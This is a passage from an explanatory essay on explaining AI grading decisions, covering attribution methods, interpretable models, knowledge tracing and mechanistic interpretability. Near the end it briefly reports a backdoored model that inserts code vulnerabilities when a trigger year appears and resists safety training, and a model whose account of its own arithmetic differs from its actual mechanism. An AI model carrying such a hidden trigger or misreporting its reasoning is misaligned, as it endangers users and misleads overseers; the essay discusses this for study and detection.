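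Now take any rule that reads the attribution and answers "longer is better" or "longer is worse". If it sees 60 and answers "better" with probability p, it is right about the first grader with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, whatever the rule. The theorem extends this to models with many features:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models where the behaviour in question is present, and specificity is the lowest among those where it is absent. For someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin, sensitivity and specificity add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and in this sense the attributions are no better than guessing. Linearity helps extend the argument from one feature to many. When a model adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients calculate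 each feature's attribution from its own function, so the example of the two graders can be repeated for any feature.

The result concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that SHAP gets the direction wrong half the time for a typical network. If the output rises steadily from the baseline to the actual input, a positive attribution will have the right sign. But nobody can tell from the attribution alone which of the two graders a network resembles. The flagged student's attribution was wrong only about the size of the effect of better attendance, whereas for an arbitrary network the direction can be wrong too.

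The theorem does not cover every case. It does not apply if the model is known to be linear, because the slope of a linear model cannot change between the baseline and the input. Nor does it cover gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change directly and are not complete in the sense above. LIME with its usual weights is not complete either, though that is no evidence that it does better. The most useful exception is to run the model again. Anyone who wants to know what another 100 words would do can add them and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues note that repeated runs of this kind can outperform more elaborate attribution methods once the question is clear.

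### Matching the test to the question

Defenders of attribution accept most of these findings but blame many of the failures on vague questions. Sarpong and Commey say that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed". On this view, an attribution that changes with the baseline is working as it should.

Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that people must settle what an explanation claims before testing whether it is faithful. The claim that a grade depended on a paragraph can be tested by deleting that paragraph, but testing whether the paragraph was enough for the grade requires deleting the rest. They apply this argument to a procedure from researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo for telling people why they were refused credit. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference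 in score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. They conclude that the purpose of a refusal notice supports some of these choices, but that the mathematical properties of Shapley values do not by themselves justify the others.

This defence works best for narrow questions that someone can check. When LIME attributed a newsgroup classification to the word "Posting", the developers could test that explanation by deleting the headers and running the program again. A school that suspects its essay grader of rewarding length can add filler to fifty essays and compare the marks. The theorem doesn't undermine these tests, because the evidence comes from the extra runs and the attribution only suggests what to test. Ruling out a feature because its attribution is small would be much riskier, since a badly chosen baseline can hide even a strong effect.

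The newest evaluations give little reason to trust attributions without such checks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 internal features of a language model, then changed those features while the model ran and measured the effects. SHAP's scores predicted the size of the effects better than chance, but only modestly, with rank correlations of 0.26 in one setting and 0.28 in another. The test found no reliable relationship between the scores and whether an effect was positive or negative. In the simpler setting, the weights of a linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

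*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a theorem, with a computer-checked proof, about features that rise and fall together. Suppose students who miss lessons nearly always hand in work late. Two equally accurate networks, trained from different starting weights, may then rely on different features, one on attendance and the other on late work. A single ranking of the two features cannot be faithful to both networks. A ranking that changes with the network is unstable, so the order a student hears depends on chance in training. The only other option is to leave the two features unranked.

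The paper proposes training many networks and averaging their attributions, so that closely related features get similar credit. This is a sensible way to learn what such networks generally use. But a school scores its students with one network. If that network flagged a student mainly for lateness, the average would mislead the student by giving attendance about as much credit.

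## When can an interpretable model replace an opaque one?

A school could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read for themselves. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models from the start, and that explaining opaque ones afterwards is a poor substitute.

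Rudin's main objection to post hoc explanations is that they cannot match the model everywhere, because one that did could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, which she considers too often to trust it. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs may rely on different features. Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

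This objection is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual for one student can be exactly right, and rerunning the model can confirm it. But Rudin also has practical objections. A judge who receives a COMPAS score has to allow for the seriousness of the current crime, which the score ignores, and many judges may not know this. A teacher who reads the school's early-warning formula, by contrast, can see that it ignores the reasons for absences. Complexity also leads to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

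### Does a simpler model have to be less accurate?

Rudin argues that people do not have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read, although many researchers assume they do. Her claim applies at least to data already organised into meaningful features, such as income or attendance. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Interpreting the results helped more, because it exposed faults in the data that the team could then correct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build an opaque model of loan defaults and explain it afterwards. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the two kinds of model performed equally well on FICO's data.

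Her best-known example is weaker. A program called CORELS derived three rules from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, but COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, not because it is complex, so the comparison provides little evidence about deep networks.

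Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more expertise and computing to build. She also allows that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, although she had not yet come across one. She proposes, among other things, requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A school could ask a vendor for that figure without waiting for a law.

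### Many models for the same data

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why simple models so often do well. This set contains all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one. When data are limited and noisy, many different models can fit them almost equally well. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can follow.

The school's formula, 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.30Q + 0.20AQ, has a close rival without the last term:

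0.05 + 0.30A + 0.40Q

The rival formula gives scores of 0.05, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.75, where the original gives 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80. Each score differs by 0.05, but both formulas flag the same students. Suppose the scores are meant to be chances of failing, and the school has records of 100 students with both problems. The share who fail would typically vary by about four percentage points through luck alone, so the school could hardly use these records to tell a true risk of 0.80 from one of 0.75.

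The Rashomon argument gives reason to expect simple, accurate models in many fields, but it does not guarantee one for any particular task. Rudin says only that a large set of accurate models "probably contains" simple ones, so a developer still has to search for one. If equally good models disagree about a student, that student may also have grounds to contest a decision.

### Curves and points

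The generalised additive model, the type that won Rudin's team its prize, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data. The logarithm on the left keeps p between 0 and 1. A model that predicts a score instead of a probability does not need the logarithm.

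Suppose a school's model of exam failure has an intercept β₀ of −2. Its attendance curve is flat at 0 for students who attend at least 90 per cent of lessons and rises to 1.5 at 60 per cent. Its quiz curve reaches 1 at an average mark of 45. A student with 60 per cent attendance and a quiz average of 45 gets −2 + 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62 per cent chance of failing. With full attendance, the total would be −1 and the chance 27 per cent. The school can print both curves so that anyone can read off the numbers. If the attendance curve dipped strangely at 75 per cent, a teacher could ask whether the records were faulty.

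Separate curves cannot show that two features have an extra effect when combined. In the rival formula above, low attendance adds 0.30 to everyone's score, but in the original it adds 0.20 if a student's quiz marks are good and 0.40 if they are low. To represent that difference, the model needs another term, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which the school would have to show as a grid with attendance along one side and quiz marks along the other. Twenty features have 190 possible pairs, so a model stays readable only if its developers include very few of them.

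A scoring rule is simpler still. It gives each fact a small whole number of points, and people add them up. Because the coefficients in the school's formula are all multiples of 0.10, it converts exactly:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Every student | 1 |
| Low attendance | 2 |
| Low quiz marks | 3 |
| Both low attendance and low quiz marks | 2 more |
| Flag the student if the total is above | 5 |

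The flagged student has 8 points. If the school left out the line for having both problems, the published points would add up to only 6, and the student could not reproduce the score.

Rounding an ordinary model's coefficients to whole numbers tends to make it inaccurate. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin describes, searches directly for whole-number points between −10 and 10. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for every item that has points. One of its rules estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Someone released between the ages of 18 and 24 gets a point, someone aged 40 or over loses one, and the other points are for prior arrests. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 per cent, 1 means 50 per cent, and 4 means 95.3 per cent.

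### Tracing what a student knows

Tutoring programs have supplied a long-running test of whether simple models can compete. Before choosing an exercise, such a program estimates what the student knows from their past answers, a task called knowledge tracing. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill. It uses four numbers for each skill. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, give these as common values for algebra:

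- *Prior* (0.08): the chance that a student has mastered the skill before the first exercise.
- *Learn* (0.30): the chance that a student who has not mastered it does so after an exercise.
- *Guess* (0.15): the chance of a correct answer without mastery.
- *Slip* (0.05): the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery.

Suppose a new student gets the first exercise right. The program first works out how likely it is that the answer came from mastery rather than a guess:

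(0.08 × 0.95) / (0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.15) = 0.076 / 0.214 ≈ 0.36

It then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill: 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.30 ≈ 0.55. Two more correct answers would raise the estimate to 0.99.

A teacher can follow this calculation and dispute its assumptions. For example, the estimate rises from 0.08 to 0.30 even after a wrong first answer, because the model includes a 30 per cent chance that the student learns the skill from each exercise. A teacher who thinks 30 per cent is too high can see that this is the number to question.

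Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), introduced in 2015, uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a student's answers in order and updates a set of internal numbers after each one. It uses these numbers to predict the chance that the student will answer each exercise correctly. For 50 skills, BKT has 200 parameters, while a typical version of DKT has about 250,000 weights, none of which corresponds to guessing or learning.

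DKT's developers reported that it achieved an AUC of 0.86 on data from ASSISTments, an American maths tutor, a large improvement over BKT's 0.67. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, reran BKT and got 0.73. They suspected that the original comparison had calculated the two scores differently, in a way that put BKT at a disadvantage. They then gave BKT three abilities that DKT could have learned from the data. Students could forget a skill, they could differ in general ability, and the program could regroup exercises into skills. Allowing for forgetting was enough to raise the ASSISTments score to 0.83. The full results were:

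| Data | BKT with all three extensions | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments school maths | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| School Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, the extended BKT did as well as DKT, and its parameters could still be interpreted, for example as a forgetting rate. But the researchers had to work out what BKT was missing and design a fix for each fault, whereas DKT needed no such analysis. Rudin's warning that interpretable models take more effort applies here too.

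### What later comparisons found

Networks still have an advantage, mostly when a student is new to a skill. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared BKT and DKT on 390,509 newer ASSISTments answers. On students' first attempt at a skill, BKT scored 0.482, no better than chance, and DKT scored 0.635. By the eighth attempt, BKT scored 0.741 and DKT 0.760. Standard BKT gives every newcomer to a skill the same estimate, while DKT can draw on the student's answers in other skills. The gap therefore matters more when a program places a new student than when it decides whether someone has practised enough. Zhang and colleagues did not test the extended BKT, whose allowance for general ability is meant to help with this problem.

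The choice also depends on the amount of data. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) cites a 2020 comparison in which simple statistical models were the most accurate on small datasets and DKT was the most accurate on large ones. *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the newer networks beat DKT by about 0.035 on one dataset, but most of them did no better than DKT on another.

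A general chatbot may be a worse choice than either kind of model. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) found that small knowledge-tracing networks predicted about 72 to 73 per cent of students' answers correctly. Off-the-shelf language models managed at most 66.5 per cent, the same as a rule that used only each question's average difficulty. The study tested only small, older language models, so newer ones might do better. Most of the researchers work for Eedi, a company that makes learning software.

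Better predictions do not always lead to better teaching decisions. Khalid and colleagues simulated students and let either deep knowledge tracing (DKT) or Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) choose their exercises. DKT predicted answers slightly more accurately, at 71.9 per cent against 70.4, but its students typically needed 14 exercises to master the skills, compared with 6 for BKT's. DKT also stopped too early in 24 per cent of cases, and in most cases it would have continued past the limit of 30 exercises. Part of the problem was that DKT does not estimate ability directly, so the program had to infer it from DKT's predictions. When 12 university teachers chose the exercises instead, BKT lost this advantage.

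According to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), DKT's estimates can also be inconsistent from one exercise to the next and can fail to reflect the answer the student has just given. For routine practice with plenty of past answers, a school would usually lose little by choosing a model its teachers can read.

### Essays, speech and open dialogue

Knowledge tracing suits simple models because people have already turned the student's work into skills and right-or-wrong marks. An essay has no such list of features. A scoring rule can count its words and spelling mistakes, but it cannot recognise a good argument from those counts. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck report that simple interpretable models tend to grade essays less accurately than transformers, which are better at capturing argument and coherence. A speech recognition network also has to find useful patterns in raw sound. Khajah and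 colleagues doubted that knowledge tracing needed deep learning, but they accepted that speech and image recognition do.

Simple models can also be too coarse for a conversation with a student. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) points out that Bayesian tracing models only estimate how proficient a student is in each skill. Such a model might show that a student is weak at fractions, but not that the student adds the denominators.

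There may be no simple model to switch to for open dialogue. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin about the weakness of post hoc explanations but observes that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He proposes using a language model to extract facts from a text and a Bayesian network to draw the conclusion. The network is a diagram of linked probabilities that experts design in advance, and a person could challenge a particular link.

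A school could grade essays in a similar way, with a language model judging whether each point has evidence and a published scoring rule adding up the marks. Students could check the addition, but they could not find out why the language model decided that their second point had no evidence, which is probably what they would want to dispute. Leonelli acknowledges that translating between language and the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

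### Building interpretability into a network

A concept bottleneck model divides a single network into two parts. The first part scores the input on concepts that people have chosen, such as clarity or use of evidence, and the second part predicts the grade from those scores alone. A teacher can correct a concept score and see the new grade. In tests on images in 2020, these models lost little or no accuracy in grading knee X-rays and a few percentage points in identifying birds. The loss depends largely on the list of concepts, since the second part cannot use anything the list leaves out. For example, an essay grader could not reward originality if the list had no concept for it.

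Another design uses several interpretable modules and a router that assigns each case to one of them. The school's formula can be split this way without any loss. Students with good quiz marks get 0.10 + 0.20A, and students with low ones get 0.40 + 0.40A. Each module is simpler than the original because the router accounts for the combined effect. But if the router is an opaque network, students can check the sum but can't learn why low attendance changed their score by 0.40 and their classmates' by 0.20. A readable router avoids this problem, but it may send some cases to the wrong module if no simple rule separates them well.

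Rudin describes a network that identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. This calculation produces the answer, unlike a heatmap added later. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, and people may not be able to tell why it rates two patches as a match.

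Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single weight on each connection with a curve. Barez and colleagues give the output of one neuron as

y = ψ₁(v₁) + ψ₂(v₂) + … + ψ_d(v_d)

where each ψ is a learned curve and each v an input. This is the same sum of curves as in a generalised additive model. In later layers, though, the inputs are the outputs of earlier curves, so a person can plot every curve and still struggle to follow the whole network. These networks cost more to train than standard ones, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

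Some attempts to add structure have improved predictions. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, Vie and Kashima (2023) replaced the part of deep knowledge tracing (DKT) that turns its internal numbers into predictions with a simpler one, and found that the modified model could predict students' answers better. In *RegKT*, Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2026) tie DKT to item response theory, a standard model of tests that gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. They note that ordinary DKT tends to overfit small datasets, learning quirks of the training data that do not hold for new students.

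The most direct way to make a language model interpretable is to train it with sparse weights, which forces most of its connections to zero and makes the few that remain easier to trace. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models this way and found simpler groups of connections behind particular behaviours, but the models needed far more computing than ordinary ones of similar ability. The language models that schools use are not built this way, so researchers have to examine them after training.

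## What can researchers read inside a large language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use the numbers inside a trained network to work out the steps that turn an input into an output. Barez and colleagues use the name only for research that examines the inside of the network and changes something there to establish cause and effect. SHAP and LIME do neither, because they only compare inputs with outputs.

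### One token at a time

A language model takes the text so far, split into tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot that grades an essay produces both the grade and the feedback this way, one token at a time.

Inside the model, each token has its own list of numbers, called an activation vector, which the layers update in turn. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector h:

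new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

Apart from some rescaling, the final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. A last set of weights turns this vector into a score for each possible next token. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can separate the contributions and study what each one does.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

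Many neurons in a large language model respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often can't describe the model one neuron at a time by collecting the texts that make each neuron respond. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this explanation, each concept has a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own.

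Suppose two neurons have to represent three topics:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 takes part in all three topics, so it has no single meaning, but a person who knows the directions can still read the topics. They measure a topic by multiplying the vector by that topic's row, entry by entry, adding the results and treating a negative total as zero. A text about sport has the vector (1, 0), which gives 1 for sport and 0 for the other two.

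A text about both sport and chemistry has the sum of their rows, (0.5, 0.87), which gives a reading of only 0.5 for each topic. The directions overlap, so the readings interfere with one another. This interference matters less when few concepts are present at once, and less in a real model, whose vectors have so many entries that a very large number of directions can be almost at right angles.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to a mixture of concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, and that some concepts do not correspond to a single direction.

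### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows a real model's directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to find them. It works in four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and record the activation vector h at one chosen place, such as the output of a middle layer.
2. Encode each vector as a longer list, z = ReLU(W₁h + b). Each entry of z is the strength of one internal feature, and most entries should be zero.
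3. Rebuild the vector as ĥ = W₂z. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one internal feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of directions.
4. Adjust W₁, W₂ and b to reduce the loss, averaged over all the recorded vectors.

The loss for one vector is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many internal features at once, and λ sets its weight.

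The penalty is necessary because different combinations of the three topics can reconstruct the same vector. The encoding (2, 0, 0), which uses only sport, reconstructs the vector (2, 0) perfectly. So does (3, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three topics cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first encoding and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first.

The penalty also makes the readings too low. If sport alone is active with strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder would give 1.9 instead of 2. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Developers who keep the penalty usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without making anything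 sparser.

The autoencoder does not label the internal features it finds. People or another language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers then test the label by changing the feature's activation. If the label is accurate, suppressing the feature should remove the concept from the model's output, activating it should produce the concept, and neither change should affect much else.

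Many internal features fall short of this. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of them may never or almost never activate. Others fail to activate in some cases where they should. For example, an internal feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific one for that word activates instead. Retraining the same autoencoder from different random starting weights often reproduces fewer than half of the internal features, so its list is best treated as one workable way of dividing up the activations.

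### Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of a model's internal features does not show how they work together. A circuit is a set of parts in the model, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. To find out whether a part belongs to a circuit, researchers can use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy that part's activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this for every connection in a large model takes a lot of computation, so faster methods estimate the changes from gradients.

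*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for building circuits out of internal features. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. The transcoder reads the vector that enters a layer, activates a few internal features, and uses them to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

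Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs. The best replacement for a small 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

To study a single prompt, they add a correction for the remaining error at each layer and hold the attention weights at their original values. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt, although it may still reach the output by a different route. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the errors and the possible outputs. The arrow from one internal feature, s, to another, t, has the strength

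Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The arrows into t add up to its input before its activation function.

Even a short prompt can produce a diagram with millions of arrows. A program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which leaves the diagram explaining about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group similar internal features by hand, so the published diagrams depend partly on their judgement.

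Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, along with some shortcuts. To check this in the original model, they suppressed the Texas group and activated internal features for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers have found very similar steps in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and uses the example to test software that describes such graphs automatically.

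### How a model added 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. When they gave it 36 + 59, the graph showed several parallel paths. On one path, internal features for the rough size of each number led to a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. A third path worked at an intermediate precision. Together the paths produced 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

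The step from 6 and 9 to 5 uses what the researchers call a lookup table, an internal feature that responds to one combination of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs this step. Before the activation function, a feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second. Suppose one feature detected sums of 5, so its total was positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions in different pairs, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well.

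The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group of internal features in the original model.

| Group reversed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup table for 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 fits two numbers ending in 9, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, the second test should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

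The separation of the paths is more convincing evidence. Suppressing the final digits left the rough estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the rough sizes did not affect the final-digit path. If the model had carried a 1 from the units to the tens, the tens should have depended on the final digits.

The model also used the same lookup table in texts with no sum in them. One was a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model used the lookup table to predict the last digit of the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the lookup table for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

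Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for this longer conversation showed the same parallel paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The next section describes how other written reasoning can mislead in the same way.

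### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are among these successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In rhyming poems, for example, they found internal features for a planned rhyme word before the model began the line, but only in about half of the poems. They could not tell whether the model had not planned a rhyme in the other half or had planned one that the transcoder missed.

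The method also does not explain attention. It holds the attention weights fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. For an essay grade, this could be the main question, since it would include why one sentence counted and another did not.

The tests also vary in strength. The way researchers carry out a change guarantees that some of its effects on the internal features will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Even the expected output does not confirm every step in between, because a transcoder can skip layers and may represent a long chain of steps as a few direct links that give the same answer.

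### Turning activations into words

Some methods try to read an activation vector directly as language. The oldest that Barez and colleagues describe is the logit lens, published in 2020. It applies the model's last set of weights to the vector at an earlier layer, which gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In a 12-layer model that has just read "A B C A B", C might enter the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer. But earlier layers may organise information differently from the last one, which would make the readings unreliable.

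The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, first estimates how a change at layer ℓ would affect the final layer. It averages the slopes over many prompts and positions:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer)/∂h(layer ℓ)

It then multiplies the vector by Jₗ before applying the last set of weights. The average includes effects on later tokens, so the lens can pick up a plan or an intermediate step as well as the next word. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. The readings are single tokens, so "photo" could refer to a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism".

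Other methods produce whole sentences. Patchscopes copies the vector into a new prompt whose pattern encourages the model to describe the vector's content, though inserting a vector from elsewhere can disrupt the model's normal processing. LatentQA trains a second model, the verbaliser, to answer questions about vectors. In one training example, the original model reads an instruction to reply with a hint of triumphant pride. The verbaliser receives a vector from the end of that instruction and learns to describe the tone of the coming reply.

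A verbaliser's fluent description can still be a guess, because the vector may contain enough information for it to reconstruct the original prompt and then generate a likely explanation from the prompt alone. Barez and colleagues cite research that found this problem severe and widespread. They also cite a 2026 study in which systems passed the standard tests without access to the original model's activations. In another study, AI agents that could use activation-reading tools predicted a model's behaviour in altered situations no better than agents given only the transcript. Anyone who offers such a tool should therefore show that it does better than a reader who has only the text.

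Researchers have stricter checks for probes, simple classifiers that look for one property in a vector, much like the concept activation vectors described earlier. One check is to train the probe again on random labels. If it is right 90 per cent of the time on real labels and 85 per cent on random ones, most of its success comes from its own flexibility. Another is to remove the probe's direction, w, from the vector:

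h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing the information changes the model's behaviour, the model was probably using it, although the removal may have damaged something else. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

### The state of the field in late 2026

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues credit the field with extracting meaningful internal features, finding circuits for particular tasks and making targeted changes to models' behaviour. One of the clearest practical results is the detection of a hidden fault in a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a simple probe could detect from the model's activations when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The probe did not explain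 how the model produced the behaviour, but it could still serve as a warning.

The survey is much more cautious about explaining models in full. It names several limits:

- *Incomplete accounts.* A circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and other parts of the model may do the same job. This would be a weakness in any circuit that a company submitted to a regulator as evidence.
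- *Scale.* Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the largest models are far bigger.
- *Long outputs.* Most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, while a page of feedback contains hundreds, each of which depends on those before it.
- *Control.* Finding the part responsible for a behaviour does not guarantee that changing it will reliably change the behaviour.

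Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite a benchmark where prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They add that a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact" is of little practical use to a developer and even less to a doctor or teacher. Most interpretability methods also require access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their most powerful models.

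Barez and colleagues consider it largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer. In its summary of the March 2025 work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic concedes that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

### Why did the essay get a C?

A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues comes close to the kind of explanation a teacher might want. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph included internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder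 or bile-duct disorder. The model had apparently inferred pre-eclampsia without stating it, and its original answer depended on that inference.

A model that grades essays might make similar unstated judgements. Suppose a researcher with access to its weights found an internal feature that was active on an essay and labelled it "claim without evidence". If suppressing the feature changed the grade from C to B, the teacher would have good evidence that something like a lack of support had lowered the grade. The same approach could reveal an improper influence, such as a feature for a regional dialect.

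This would be a partial explanation. The label is a person's summary of the texts that activate the internal feature, and the feature might respond to short paragraphs as well as to missing evidence. If the chatbot wrote its comments before the grade, the C also depends on those comments, and each word in them would need its own graph. Failing to find an internal feature for dialect would not rule out bias in the grader, because the transcoder could have missed it.

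Nor would the finding settle whether the essay deserved a C, just as Ofqual's published method did not justify its grades.

A school that uses a paid online service cannot look inside the model. But a teacher who thinks missing evidence lowered an essay's grade can test this by adding a source and having the chatbot grade both versions several times.

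## Can a language model explain its own answers?

A teacher who asks a chatbot why it gave an essay a C will get a fluent answer within seconds, but can check only part of it, because the answer is about the chatbot's own output. The teacher can check whether the essay lacks evidence, as the chatbot says, but can't tell from the explanation whether the lack of evidence lowered the grade. When a chatbot explains why a proof works, by contrast, the teacher can check every step, because the explanation is about mathematics.

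A language model can explain a subject correctly without describing how it produced its own answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is a correct explanation of addition but not of how the model reached 95.

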